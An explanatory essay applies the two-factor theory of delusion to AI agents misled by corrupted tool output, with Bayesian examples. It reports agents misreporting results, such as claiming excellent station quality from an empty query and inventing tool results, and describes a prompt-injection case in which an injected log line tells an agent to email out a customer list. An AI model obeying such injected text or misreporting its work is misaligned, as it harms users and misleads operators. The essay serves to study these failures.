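# How AI agents form false beliefs from corrupted tool feedback

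## How does a tool's output become an agent's belief?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it reasons about a task, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. A tool return is whatever the tool sends back, such as a search result, the contents of a file or the output of a program. An agent that repairs a server or searches a database has almost no other way to observe that system. When a return misrepresents the world, the agent can form a false picture of its task or its own situation and act on it for hours. The two-factor account of delusion, from psychology, offers a way to analyze these failures. It explains delusions by an abnormal input combined with a failure to evaluate the belief that the input suggests. Applying this account to agents requires some explanation of how text from a tool becomes anything like a belief.

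### The loop

Suppose a company's checkout service is failing and an operator asks an agent to repair it. The briefing consists of the operator's instructions and a description of the situation. The agent calls a tool that reads the service's log and finds the line "connection to database refused". It infers that the database is down, calls another tool to restart it, and checks whether customers can pay again. If they can, it reports success and stops; otherwise, it goes back to the log.

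Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents a toolkit for building agents on the company's Claude models, illustrates the same cycle with an example of fixing broken code. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again, and ends the loop with a message that all three now pass. A harder task can take dozens of tool calls in a row.

A model's context is all the text it has in front of it at a given step, including the briefing, the tool descriptions, every call and return so far, and its own earlier reasoning. Nothing clears the context between turns, so once the agent has written "the database is down", the model reads that sentence at the next step alongside the log line that prompted it. When the context is nearly full in a long session, Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary that keeps key decisions, so a diagnosis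 may remain after the log lines behind it are gone. Evidence can also be lost when an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, because only the second agent's final answer comes back.

The model also uses parametric knowledge, meaning what it knows from training rather than from a tool. It can learn from training what "connection refused" usually means, but not whether a particular database is running this morning.

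The agent forms a world-model from these two sources, a working picture of what its environment is like and how it behaves. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates what the agent takes to be true of the present situation from how it expects the environment to respond to its actions. In the paper's example, an agent has to synthesise a compound. It knows how to heat and purify samples, but it expects the compound to survive up to 120 °C. The compound decomposes at 100 °C, so the agent ruins the sample despite working competently. A world-model can also contain situational beliefs, which are beliefs about the agent's own circumstances, such as whether the system in front of it is real or a test.

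*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning et al., 2025) describes the loop as a set of equations. The agent cannot observe the true state of its environment, so it maintains a "belief state", which it updates after each step using its memory, its last action, any reward and the latest observation. The equations for planning, acting and perceiving also include the old belief state, so a false belief affects which evidence the agent collects next. For example, an agent that wrongly blames the database will read the database's settings and may never check whether a security certificate has expired.

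### Five kinds of corrupted input

Tool output is normally treated as reliable. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, recommends that agents gain "ground truth" from the environment at each step, and gives tool results as an example. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks of tool use have largely made the same assumption. That assumption can fail in at least five ways.

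| Kind of input | What reaches the agent | In the repair task |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate return | Little or no information: empty, truncated, garbled or endlessly repeated output | The log tool returns an empty file |
| Stale return | Information that used to be right | The tool returns yesterday's log, from an outage that has ended |
| Plausible but wrong return | A well-formed falsehood that nobody planted | A monitoring tool reports on another database with a similar name |
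| Poisoned return | A falsehood that someone planted to mislead the agent | An intruder adds lines to the log that blame the firewall |
| False briefing | A wrong account of the situation, before any tool runs | The operator writes that this is a test copy, though real customers use it |

An agent can form a false belief from a degenerate return, such as an empty result. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent for factory data that had to look up defects at a bonding station. The agent queried the database with a plausible identifier it had made up, and the query returned no rows. It concluded that no failures were on record and reported that quality at the station was excellent.

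Much depends on whether the tool returns an error when it fails. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, distinguish signalled failures, in which the tool returns an error, from unsignalled ones, in which it reports success but returns nothing usable, such as an account balance of "#Zx!!". Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model they studied most closely, almost never misled the user after a signalled failure, and nearly all of its false reports followed unsignalled ones.

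Stale and wrong tool outputs can overlap. Yang and colleagues rewrote search results to name Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor of Germany, as the current one. That answer is believable partly because it was once correct. In another condition, they rewrote the results to give the chancellor as "11", the right answer to an unrelated question.

Tool output that an attacker has poisoned may be worded exactly like an honest mistake. For example, the same log line blaming the firewall could come from a badly configured logger or from an intruder who wants the agent to switch the firewall off. The intruder, however, can choose the most damaging falsehood and plant support for it elsewhere.

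A false briefing can mislead an agent before it calls any tool. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes, among the conditions that provoke errors in agents, instructions with ambiguous, incomplete or misleading content that comes to light only once the agent begins to act. A briefing can also give an agent false beliefs about its situation, like those Claude models held when they treated the real internet as a simulation.

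### Obeying an order, inventing a result

A tool's output can contain instructions as well as claims. Suppose the intruder writes into the log that the agent should email the customer list to an outside address, and the agent does so. This is prompt injection, and *AI Agent Systems* (2026) notes that it can manipulate an agent's use of tools or override its policies. The agent has followed instructions from the wrong party, but it need not have believed anything false. One defence, which Sethi and colleagues mention, is to train models on a hierarchy of instructions that ranks tool outputs below the system's and the user's instructions. This does little about the log line that gives the firewall as the cause, because that line contains no instruction and only supports a wrong diagnosis.

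Agents also report results that no tool gave them. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 agents working with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, between 0 and 42.5% of the recorded runs contained tool results even though no call had run. Much of this was caused by the harness, the program that connects the model to its tools. It let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same response, then ended the run without executing the call, so there was no tool output to mislead the agent. Lin and colleagues treat hallucination in agents as typically an error of this kind, which arises in the agent's own processing.

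Real cases mix the categories, and a false belief about the environment doesn't prove that the tool's return was corrupted. At the bonding station, the agent invented an identifier and the database correctly returned no record under that name. The false belief came from how the agent interpreted that result. In a case from Zhang and colleagues, an agent had to message two coworkers about their invalid passwords. It failed to switch from the first conversation to the second, and the screen still clearly showed the first coworker's name. The agent continued as though the switch had worked and sent him the message meant for the second coworker.

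### What "belief" can mean for a model

Philosophers disagree about whether language models believe anything. Dispositionalists hold that believing the database is down means being disposed to act, and perhaps to think, accordingly. Interpretationists attribute the belief if doing so predicts the agent's behaviour well enough. Representationalists require an internal state that stands for the proposition. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews these theories and finds that almost all of them allow agents built on language models to have beliefs.

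The interpretationist view of belief is the easiest to apply. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts this view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one predicts what it will do. This can be tested by experiment. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) took 500 cases in each of three fields (screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments) and asked a range of models sixteen questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They then checked whether a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. It ranked those answers correctly about 80 to 95%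 of the time for the most capable models, but did much worse for weak ones.

In one experiment, two models reasoned about a case several times and gave a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in their answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. A belief in this sense is at least partly specific to one run and its context, so a corrupted tool output can mislead one run of a model but not another.

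There are three ways to measure such a belief: what the model says, what it does, and what its internal activations encode.

The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, defines a model's belief as the probability it gives when asked. In the strongest models Smolin and Wilder tested, this probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. It was much less predictive in weak models.

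A model's actions can reveal more than the probability it states. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate context, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability included all the information the model was using, also knowing its decision would not help an observer predict the true diagnosis. It did help, so the models' decisions drew on information that their stated probabilities left out, although the gap was small in the strongest models.

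Activations are the numbers a model computes between reading its input and producing its output. Researchers read them with a probe, a small separate classifier that learns to tell one condition from another. Yang and colleagues trained probes on activations recorded just after a code-running tool returned either a correct or a corrupted number. In three models, the probes scored between 0.993 and 1.000 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

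These measures can disagree badly. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems and tested four small models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. Probes identified the corrupted problems with scores above 0.98 but were almost useless for predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. The models' stated confidence was no better, because it clustered at two values and the answers were wrong about equally often at both. A model's written reasoning can also differ from its answer. Yang and colleagues found that when two Qwen reasoning models gave the corrupted number as their final answer to a calculation, their reasoning had mentioned the correct number in 64 to 73% of runs.

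The probe results alone don't show that a model disbelieves the bad return. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for an internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Use means that the model draws on the state when it produces its output. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, and the arithmetic results seem to be an example. An agent's written statements are also uncertain evidence. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that it is hard to tell a real change of belief from role-play, so an agent that writes that its surroundings are only a simulation may not believe it.

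### How far a return should move a belief

To call an agent's handling of a return faulty, one needs a standard for sound handling. The usual one is Bayes' rule, which has a convenient form in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the agent gives a hypothesis before it sees the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds it should give afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the hypothesis is false.

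Suppose the repair agent starts with a 20% probability that the database is down, or odds of 1 to 4. The line "connection refused" appears in 90% of cases when the database is down and in 10% when something else is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 9. Seeing that line therefore raises the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%, which makes a restart look reasonable.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the tool has returned an old log, and that old logs contain the line 30% of the time whether or not the database is down now. The probability of seeing the line becomes 0.6 if the database is down (halfway between 0.9 and 0.3) and 0.2 if it is not (halfway between 0.1 and 0.3). The likelihood ratio drops to 3 and the posterior odds to 3 to 4, which is about a 43% probability that the database is down. The agent should check the log's date before it restarts anything.

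*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) describes the agent's problem as deciding when tool feedback should be "trusted, discounted, or ignored". Trusting a result means multiplying the odds of a belief by the result's full likelihood ratio, discounting it means moving the ratio towards 1, and ignoring it means setting the ratio to 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The agent should have used a ratio of about 1 when judging the bonding station from the empty result, because a query with a made-up identifier finds no rows whether the station is flawless or failing. The result was evidence only about the identifier. Each rereading of the same log also has a ratio of 1.

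*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to following Bayes' theorem. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that models generally violate the theorem when they answer without reasoning. They also report that modern reasoning models can compute the correct posterior when it has an exact formula, and can closely approximate it when it doesn't if they can also run code. Part of their evidence comes from an invented world of protein classes, in which the evaluators set the prior and the rules that link each class to its test results. A repair agent has no such rules, so it has to judge for itself how likely "connection refused" would be if the log were old, the tool faulty or an intruder at work.

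## What is the two-factor account of delusion?

The two-factor account grew out of attempts to explain the Capgras delusion, in which a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse. The patient usually agrees that the supposed impostor looks almost exactly like that person. The delusion can follow brain damage or accompany psychiatric illness. It is rare, and doctors have mostly reported it one patient at a time, according to *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*.

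The standard American psychiatric manual defines a delusion as a false belief, based on a faulty inference about the outside world, that a person holds despite obvious proof to the contrary and the disagreement of nearly everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) lists problems with this definition. A delusion can be true, as when a man with a delusion that his wife is unfaithful happens to be right. It can also be about the person's own mind, as when a woman thinks that other people put thoughts into her head. Two-factor theorists have mostly studied monothematic delusions, which concern a single theme in someone whose other beliefs are unremarkable. They therefore have to explain both why the person has a bizarre belief and why they have only one.

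### Maher's one-factor view

The psychologist Brendan Maher argued from the 1970s that people with delusions reason normally about abnormal experiences. Nie (2023), in *Revisiting Maher's One-Factor Theory of Delusion*, quotes his view that the thinking behind patients' explanations is "essentially indistinguishable" from that of scientists and people in general. On Maher's account, the brain compares what it expects with what it perceives. A mismatch produces a vague feeling that something is significant, and the person looks for a cause.

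Maher described how he once shaved off his beard and a colleague, noticing that something about him was different, decided that he was wearing a new kind of tie. The colleague felt a real change and explained it wrongly, without any disorder of reasoning. Maher thought that a patient with Capgras explains a feeling wrongly in much the same way, but the patient's feeling is far stronger and should never have occurred.

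Maher also cited an experiment that Torsten Nielsen published in 1963. *The clinical significance of anomalous experience in the explanation of monothematic delusions* (Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett, 2021) describes how healthy participants made hand movements while watching a hand that, in some trials, moved differently from their own. Many of them gave explanations that resembled delusions, such as hypnosis, magnetism or an outside physical force. Only two of the 28 guessed that an artificial hand was involved. The experiment supports Maher's view of how people first explain an odd experience, but it doesn't show why someone would keep such an explanation for months while relatives argued against it.

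### The missing bodily response

If Maher was right, Capgras patients must have some abnormal experience that suggests an impostor. Ellis and Young proposed one in 1990, starting from prosopagnosia, a condition in which people cannot recognise faces they know. Some people with prosopagnosia still respond to familiar faces without realising it. Their skin conducts electricity slightly better, which is a sign of activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls involuntary reactions. Ellis and Young suggested that the reverse happens in Capgras, where the patient recognises the face but lacks the bodily response.

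Later studies confirmed the prediction. *Abductive inference and delusional belief* (Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton, 2010) cites four in which Capgras patients showed small skin responses to faces, no larger for familiar people than for strangers. Healthy people and psychiatric patients without delusions respond much more strongly to faces they know. The finding is consistent, but *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome* points out that the evidence comes from only a handful of case studies.

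The same response can be missing in people who have no delusion. In 1995 Tranel, Damasio and Damasio reported on patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. These patients also failed to respond more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, yet they still identified their spouses and other relatives. So the missing response cannot be enough to cause the delusion.

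Max Coltheart, Robyn Langdon, Martin Davies, Ryan McKay and others concluded that deluded patients must have a second abnormality, in their ability to evaluate beliefs. The first factor, the missing response, supplies the content of the delusion, and the second explains why the patient believes it. McKay (2019), in *Measles, Magic and Misidentifications*, describes this as a dissociation between "false data" and "false belief".

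Coltheart and colleagues argued that the same pattern holds for other monothematic delusions. For each delusion, they identified an abnormality that could suggest the belief, then pointed to people who have a similar abnormality without the belief.

| Delusion | Abnormality that could suggest it | People with a similar abnormality and no delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Capgras: "That is a stranger who looks like my wife" | Familiar faces produce no extra bodily response | Patients with ventromedial frontal damage |
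| Frégoli: "People I know are following me in disguise" | Strangers' faces produce a bodily response | A patient to whom strangers' faces felt highly familiar |
| Cotard: "I am dead" | Nothing produces a bodily response | People whose autonomic nervous system has failed |
| Mirrored-self misidentification: "The person in the mirror isn't me" | The patient treats mirrors as windows | Other patients who no longer understand mirrors |
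| Alien control: "Other people can move my arm" | Voluntary movements don't feel voluntary | A patient who gets no sensory feedback from movement |
| Somatoparaphrenia: "This arm belongs to someone else" | The left arm is paralysed | Many people with left-sided paralysis |

Some rows have better support than others. Many people with a paralysed left arm know the arm is their own. For Frégoli and Cotard, however, the abnormality in the middle column was only a hypothesis in 2010, because nobody had measured bodily responses in patients with those delusions.

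Theorists also disagree about what the patient consciously experiences. Coltheart and colleagues think that a man with Capgras is unaware of the missing response, and that the first thing he is conscious of is the belief "This person isn't my wife", so they speak of abnormal data instead of abnormal experience. Nie sets out several alternatives: the patient may feel a lack of warmth or familiarity, he may feel only that something about the woman is odd, or he may seem to see an impostor directly. These differ in how much reasoning the delusion requires. A patient who seems to see an impostor only has to accept what he sees, while one who merely senses something odd has to come up with the impostor explanation himself.

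### A reasonable mistake that the patient fails to correct

A theory of delusion has to explain why the patient adopts the belief and why he keeps it. *Delusions in The Two-Factor Theory* notes that versions of the two-factor account differ mainly over what the second factor is and whether it explains adoption or maintenance. If it affects adoption, the patient accepts an idea that a healthy person would dismiss at once. If it affects maintenance, someone with the same abnormality but without the second factor might also accept the idea for a while, but would then drop it.

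Coltheart and colleagues place the fault in how people maintain a delusion. They treat forming a delusion as inference to the best explanation and model it with Bayes' rule. Suppose a stroke disconnects a man's face recognition from his autonomic nervous system. He comes home, sees his wife and has no bodily response. The woman is either his wife or a stranger who looks like her. In their illustration, the man begins with a probability of 1 in 100 that she is a stranger. The chance of no response is 999 in 1,000 if she is a stranger and 1 in 1,000 if she is his wife.

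prior odds of a stranger = 1 to 99

likelihood ratio = 0.999 ÷ 0.001 = 999

posterior odds of a stranger = 999 to 99, or about 10 to 1

The man should now be about 91% sure that the woman is a stranger. Coltheart and colleagues conclude that his reasoning has been rational so far, which is close to Maher's view.

The patient then encounters more evidence that the woman is his wife. Friends say so, her wedding ring has his wife's initials in it, and she knows things that only his wife could know. Coltheart and colleagues conjecture that patients with ventromedial damage also believe at first that their wife is a stranger, but give up the belief because of this later evidence. Capgras patients reject the evidence or explain it away, sometimes by inventing small differences between the "stranger" and the real wife.

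Under the model, a man can be surprised by such evidence, but once he has seen it he should accept that it is there. Suppose he is 99% sure that she is a stranger, and thinks that evidence like the ring has a 1% chance of turning up if he is right and a 90% chance if he is wrong. He should then expect to see it with a probability of just under 2%. After he sees the ring, his odds that she is a stranger would fall from 99 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, and a second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength would leave him almost certain that she was his wife. A patient who is still convinced that she is a stranger after weeks of such evidence has made a serious error somewhere.

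Coltheart and colleagues use the case of a woman known as AR to explain why such a patient does not become deluded about everything. AR believed that her paralysed left arm was her mother's. The delusion disappeared when doctors ran ice water into her left ear during a routine test, but it had returned two hours later. Ice water in the left ear activates the right side of the brain, including parts of the frontal lobe that they suspect people use to revise beliefs. They infer that AR's capacity to revise beliefs was weak but not destroyed. A weak capacity could still deal with passing odd thoughts, but not with evidence that returns every time a man looks at his wife.

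The same idea could explain why some delusions come and go. The patient gives in when the family argues, but the response is still missing, so the delusion returns once they stop. However, AR is a single patient, and the ice water may have restored some sense that the arm was hers. If so, it relieved the first factor, and doctors learned little about the second.

### Discounting the prior

McKay (2012), in *Delusional Inference*, accepts the two factors but thinks the patient's reasoning goes wrong from the start. He objects first to the prior of 1 in 100, because a man who saw his wife once a day would then expect an impostor more than three times a year. McKay substitutes 0.00027, about one impostor every ten years, which he still considers generous. With the other figures unchanged, the probability of a stranger after the missing response is only 21%, so a man who followed Bayes' rule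 would still believe she was his wife.

Coltheart and colleagues could reply that the likelihood ratio of 999 is also only an illustration. A ratio above about 3,700 would make it more probable than not that the woman is a stranger, even with McKay's prior. But a higher ratio causes a problem later in their account, because the missing response is still there when friends begin to argue. McKay asks why the word of friends would outweigh it in patients with ventromedial damage if the wife's own word did not. Coltheart and colleagues also admit that they know of no evidence that these patients ever believe their wife is a stranger.

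McKay also objects that a man who cannot revise his beliefs in the light of new evidence could not take account of the missing bodily response either, since that is new evidence too. For the two-factor account to work, he would have to suffer the first impairment, form the belief, and then suffer the second before anyone could persuade him that it was false.

McKay proposes instead that patients have a bias towards explanatory adequacy. They give too much weight to how well a hypothesis explains the striking evidence, and too little to how improbable it was beforehand. In his model, a number x sets the strength of the bias. With two hypotheses and a positive x, each prior moves towards one half:

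biased prior = prior + x × (0.5 − prior)

When x is 0, the person follows Bayes' rule. When x is 0.02, the prior for the stranger rises from 0.00027 to about 0.0103, and the missing response then makes the man 91% sure that she is a stranger. Coltheart and colleagues reached the same result, because the bias produces almost exactly the prior that McKay considered absurd. In his model, though, that prior is a symptom of the disorder. Making the original prior smaller would hardly matter, since a bias of this size raises even a one-in-a-million prior to about 1 in 100.

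McKay's version removes the timing problem and no longer requires patients with ventromedial damage to go through a brief delusion, but it explains less well why delusions persist. The wedding ring is also striking evidence, and the hypothesis that the woman is his wife explains it far better. A patient who is too easily swayed by good explanations should therefore go back to believing that she is his wife.

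### Prediction error

McKay connects the bias he proposes to a rival research programme, prediction-error theory. A prediction error is a mismatch between what someone expects and what happens, and the brain uses such errors to revise beliefs. Prediction-error theorists such as Phil Corlett, who studies psychosis at Yale, argue that delusions arise when the brain generates these errors inappropriately. Trivial events then seem important, and the person forms strange beliefs to make sense of them. On this view, a single fault can disturb both perception and belief.

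McKay describes a 2007 experiment by Corlett and others in which participants learned which foods led to allergic reactions while a scanner recorded their brain activity. In healthy people, part of the right prefrontal cortex responded strongly when an outcome violated what they had learned and weakly when the outcome confirmed it. In patients with delusions, the two responses did not differ significantly, and the difference was smaller in patients whose delusions were more severe. These patients had psychosis, so the experiment doesn't show that the same fault causes Capgras after a brain injury.

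McKay suggests that the first factor generates a prediction error and the second amplifies it. *Explaining delusional beliefs* (2019) develops a hybrid of the two theories that depends partly on the precision of the abnormal signal, and *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* also argues that the theories can be combined. McKay concedes that if both factors work by making evidence more striking, either might be enough to cause a delusion by itself. This conflicts with two-factor theorists' original argument for a second factor, which was that the first is never enough.

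Corlett (2019) doubts that the theories fit together. He takes Coltheart to mean that the prediction error in Capgras is sound, because a man who expects a bodily response and gets none has good reason to be surprised. In Corlett's own data, however, the error signal is abnormal, and he asks two-factor theorists which factor he is measuring. He also argues that beliefs sometimes alter perception. If they do, damage to belief evaluation could produce both the strange experience and the delusion, so theorists would not need to posit two independent faults.

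### The lesion evidence

Corlett's best-known challenge concerns the patients with ventromedial damage, whose lack of delusions was the main reason for proposing a second factor in Capgras. Corlett (2019) found that Tranel and Damasio (1994) had described the same four patients in more detail. The patients lacked skin responses to almost all psychologically significant images, not only to familiar faces. Corlett concludes that they are a poor comparison for Capgras patients, whose problem is supposed to be specific to faces.

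He also found damage beyond the ventromedial cortex. Two of the four patients had damage to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, where some two-factor theorists had placed belief evaluation. If damage there disables belief evaluation, those two patients should have been deluded. The finding also contradicts Coltheart and colleagues, who wrote in 2010 that these patients had no damage to the lateral parts of the right frontal lobe.

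However, Corlett's two points don't strengthen each other. If the four patients never had the first factor, nobody would expect them to have Capgras, even if their belief evaluation was impaired.

McKay replies that Langdon and Coltheart discussed the breadth of the patients' deficit in 2000 and turned to other cases because of it. On the second point, he says that most two-factor theorists had located belief evaluation only roughly, in the right hemisphere or the right frontal cortex. The dorsolateral region is also large, so an injury there could miss the circuits that evaluate beliefs. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because two-factor theorists could explain away any patient who has damage in the region but no delusion. Corlett accepts that the theory doesn't depend on this location, but objects that two-factor theorists kept citing the four patients for 19 years.

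McKay puts more weight on a 2017 study by Darby and others, which mapped the brain connections of stroke lesions in patients with Capgras and similar delusions. *Capgras Delusion in Posterior Cortical Atrophy* explains that the lesions were connected both to a region that is active when people find something familiar and to right frontal regions that are active when events violate expectations. McKay reads this as independent evidence for two factors. The result suggests that two brain systems are involved, but prediction-error theorists also study responses to violated expectations, so it doesn't clearly favour either side.

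### Does the theory need a second factor?

Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett defend an updated version of Maher's view. They count something as a factor only if it is abnormal and helps to explain why deluded people differ from others. The argument for a second factor starts from the observation that only some people with the same strange experience become deluded. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett reply that healthy people also respond differently to the same evidence. Some trust their senses more than what other people tell them, and some are more suspicious or have stronger motives for believing a particular thing. Such differences could explain why only some people become deluded, even if none of them has a disorder of reasoning.

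Some researchers compare delusions with the belief that one has been abducted by aliens. Thousands of people hold this belief, while others who have had similar experiences do not. Researchers attribute the difference to ordinary variation in how people think.

The evidence that people with delusions reason abnormally is weaker than it first appears. In a common test, an experimenter draws beads from one of two hidden jars. One jar holds 85 red beads and 15 yellow, and the other holds the reverse. People with delusions tend to decide which jar it is after seeing fewer beads than controls do. But if both jars are equally likely at the start, a single red bead makes the mostly red jar 85% probable, and Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett report that deluded people as a group come closer to the Bayesian standard than the more cautious controls. People with monothematic delusions also show little sign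 of this haste. Nor would haste explain why delusions persist, since someone who jumps to conclusions should also jump to the opposite conclusion when the evidence changes.

Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett also doubt that patients have a lasting deficit in belief evaluation. Some patients say their belief sounds absurd, so they can evaluate it to some extent. Some give it up when challenged. MF accepted that his wife was his wife after someone asked him why she was wearing a wedding ring with her initials in it. LU, who believed she was dead, abandoned the belief when someone pointed out that she could move, unlike the dead people she had seen. Coltheart and colleagues can answer that a weakened capacity would still work some of the time. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett reply that it is then hard to tell a deficit from a bias.

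They also find that the account has difficulty explaining whom patients take for an impostor. A man known as RY thought only his father had been replaced, and he had mistrusted his father before the injury that led to his delusion. A general failure to evaluate beliefs would not explain why he accepted everyone else as genuine.

Brain damage in the relevant area would not by itself show that someone has a psychological abnormality. Sullivan-Bissett warns against this inference in *Unimpaired abduction to alien abduction*. A brain injury can change someone's personality, for example, and still leave it within the normal range.

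Nie defends the second factor, arguing that a man with Capgras has better explanations available, such as that he is ill, and that a strange experience alone doesn't explain why he believes he is seeing an impostor instead. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2024), in *Revisiting Maher’s One-Factor Theory of Delusion, Again*, reply that they never said experience was sufficient. They claim that any other contributing factors are normal, and they know of no evidence that deluded people reason worse than people who deceive themselves or believe conspiracy theories. Much of the dispute therefore depends on where normal irrationality ends. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett admit that this line is hard to draw, and neither side has a measure that would settle where it falls.

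### What the second factor might be

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that Capgras patients respond abnormally to familiar faces, that this helps produce the delusion, and that something else determines who becomes deluded. Two-factor theorists disagree about what this second factor is. Coltheart and colleagues describe a failure to take in new evidence, and McKay describes a tendency to discount priors. Others have proposed an impairment of working memory or an abnormal feeling of conviction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no agreement even on whether the problem is a permanent deficit or an error in using an ability the patient still has.

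Each proposal should have consequences outside the delusion. A patient who could not take in new evidence should also fail to notice a change of government or of the weather, but McKay knows of no evidence that deluded people are so rigid. A patient with too much faith in striking evidence might be expected to fall for visual illusions more often than other people, but Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett report that there is no evidence of this either. Two-factor theorists could say that the fault is mild or affects only some subjects, but they would then need to specify how mild, or which subjects.

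Several tests could narrow the options. McKay suggests repeating the bead task with jars that are not equally likely at the start, which would show whether deluded people ignore priors. Corlett has offered to work with two-factor theorists and give his learning tasks to patients with monothematic delusions after brain damage. Both sides would record their predictions in advance. Coltheart and colleagues propose showing patients with ventromedial damage their spouses immediately after the injury. If some briefly took their spouse for a stranger, that would support the view that the belief begins as a reasonable mistake.

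## How can bad input be told apart from bad evaluation in an AI agent?

In an AI agent, the first factor of the two-factor account is a corrupted tool return or briefing instead of a missing bodily response. The second factor is a failure to weigh that input against the agent's other evidence. An agent that wrongly reports a database failure may have reasoned well from a false log or badly from an accurate one. The operator sees the same report in both cases, but a more reliable log tool would have helped only if the log was false.

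### Four combinations

Evaluation is sound here if the agent gives each tool result roughly the weight Bayes' rule would, given what the agent could know about the tool. Input and evaluation can each be good or bad, which gives four cases.

| Input | Evaluation | What to expect | When true evidence arrives later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Mostly true beliefs, with occasional errors by bad luck | The agent corrects the errors |
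| Corrupted | Sound | A false belief, held about as firmly as the tool's record justifies | The agent gives up the belief once the new evidence outweighs the old |
| Sound | Failing | A false belief that the returns don't support | The agent may misread the new evidence too |
| Corrupted | Failing | A false belief that the agent had good reason to doubt | The agent may keep the belief, or drop it as carelessly as it adopted it |

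Suppose the log tool in the repair task returns yesterday's file, and the agent blames the database. The mistake is reasonable if nothing in the file shows its age. If every line carries yesterday's date, the agent has also failed to evaluate what it read. The factory agent received a correct empty result and misread it, so only its evaluation was bad.

Later evidence is the most useful way to tell bad input from bad evaluation, but evaluation can fail in two opposite ways. A rigid agent keeps its belief whatever it reads next, while a credulous agent believes whatever it read last, so it accepts a correction at once and would accept the next falsehood just as quickly. Coltheart's and McKay's versions of the second factor differ in much the same way. An agent that gives up a false belief when corrected isn't rigid, but it may still be credulous.

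### How much one report should count

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the answer to a question is A and gives B the other 10%. It calls a tool, which reports B. When the tool works, it is right 98% of the time. When it is broken, it is stuck on one answer regardless of the truth, and that answer is B half the time. The agent gives the tool a 95% chance of working.

probability of the report if B is true = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.956

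probability of the report if A is true = 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.044

likelihood ratio = 0.956 ÷ 0.044 ≈ 21.7

posterior odds of B = 1/9 × 21.7 ≈ 2.4, a probability of about 0.71

If the agent gives the tool only a 50% chance of working, the two probabilities become 0.74 and 0.26, the ratio drops to about 2.8, and the agent should believe B with a probability of 0.24. The same report should therefore lead an agent to favour B if it gives the tool a 95% chance of working, but not if it gives the tool a 50% chance. If A is true and a normally dependable tool happens to be broken, an agent that now favours B has a false belief without having made a mistake. But if the tool's last few returns were garbled, the agent's evaluation is at fault, because it should not have given the tool a 95% chance of working.

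A surprising report should also make the agent more suspicious of the tool. In the 95% case, the probability that the tool is broken rises from 5% to about 18%.

If the agent calls the tool twice more and gets B each time, what it should believe depends on how it thinks the tool fails.

| What the agent assumes about the three reports | Belief in B |
|---|---|
| Each report has its own separate chance of a fault | Over 0.99 |
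| One fault would affect all three, and a broken tool answers at random each time | 0.94 |
| One fault would affect all three, and a broken tool is stuck on one answer | 0.80 |
| The tool always gives the same answer to the same query, whether or not it works | 0.71 |

The calculation adapts a model from *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, in which Bovens and Hartmann asked how much scientists can learn from an instrument they don't fully trust. Their unreliable instrument answers at random each time, as in the second row. Under that assumption, a second matching reading from the same instrument can be stronger evidence than a matching reading from a new one. This happens when instruments are often unreliable and an unreliable one would seldom give that answer, because the agreement then suggests that the instrument isn't answering at random. If an unreliable tool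 instead gets stuck on one answer, agreement between its readings doesn't suggest that it's reliable.

When a tool might be stuck, more identical reports can weaken the evidence that they are correct. In this example, belief in B peaks after two reports and falls to about 0.40 after a hundred, because a working tool should have made about two mistakes by then. *Too good to be true* (2016) describes the same effect in police line-ups. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased towards the suspect, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

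*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) compares several Bayesian models of this kind and finds that they differ subtly in their assumptions and behavior. Anyone who calls an agent's confidence excessive should therefore say how they think the tool fails.

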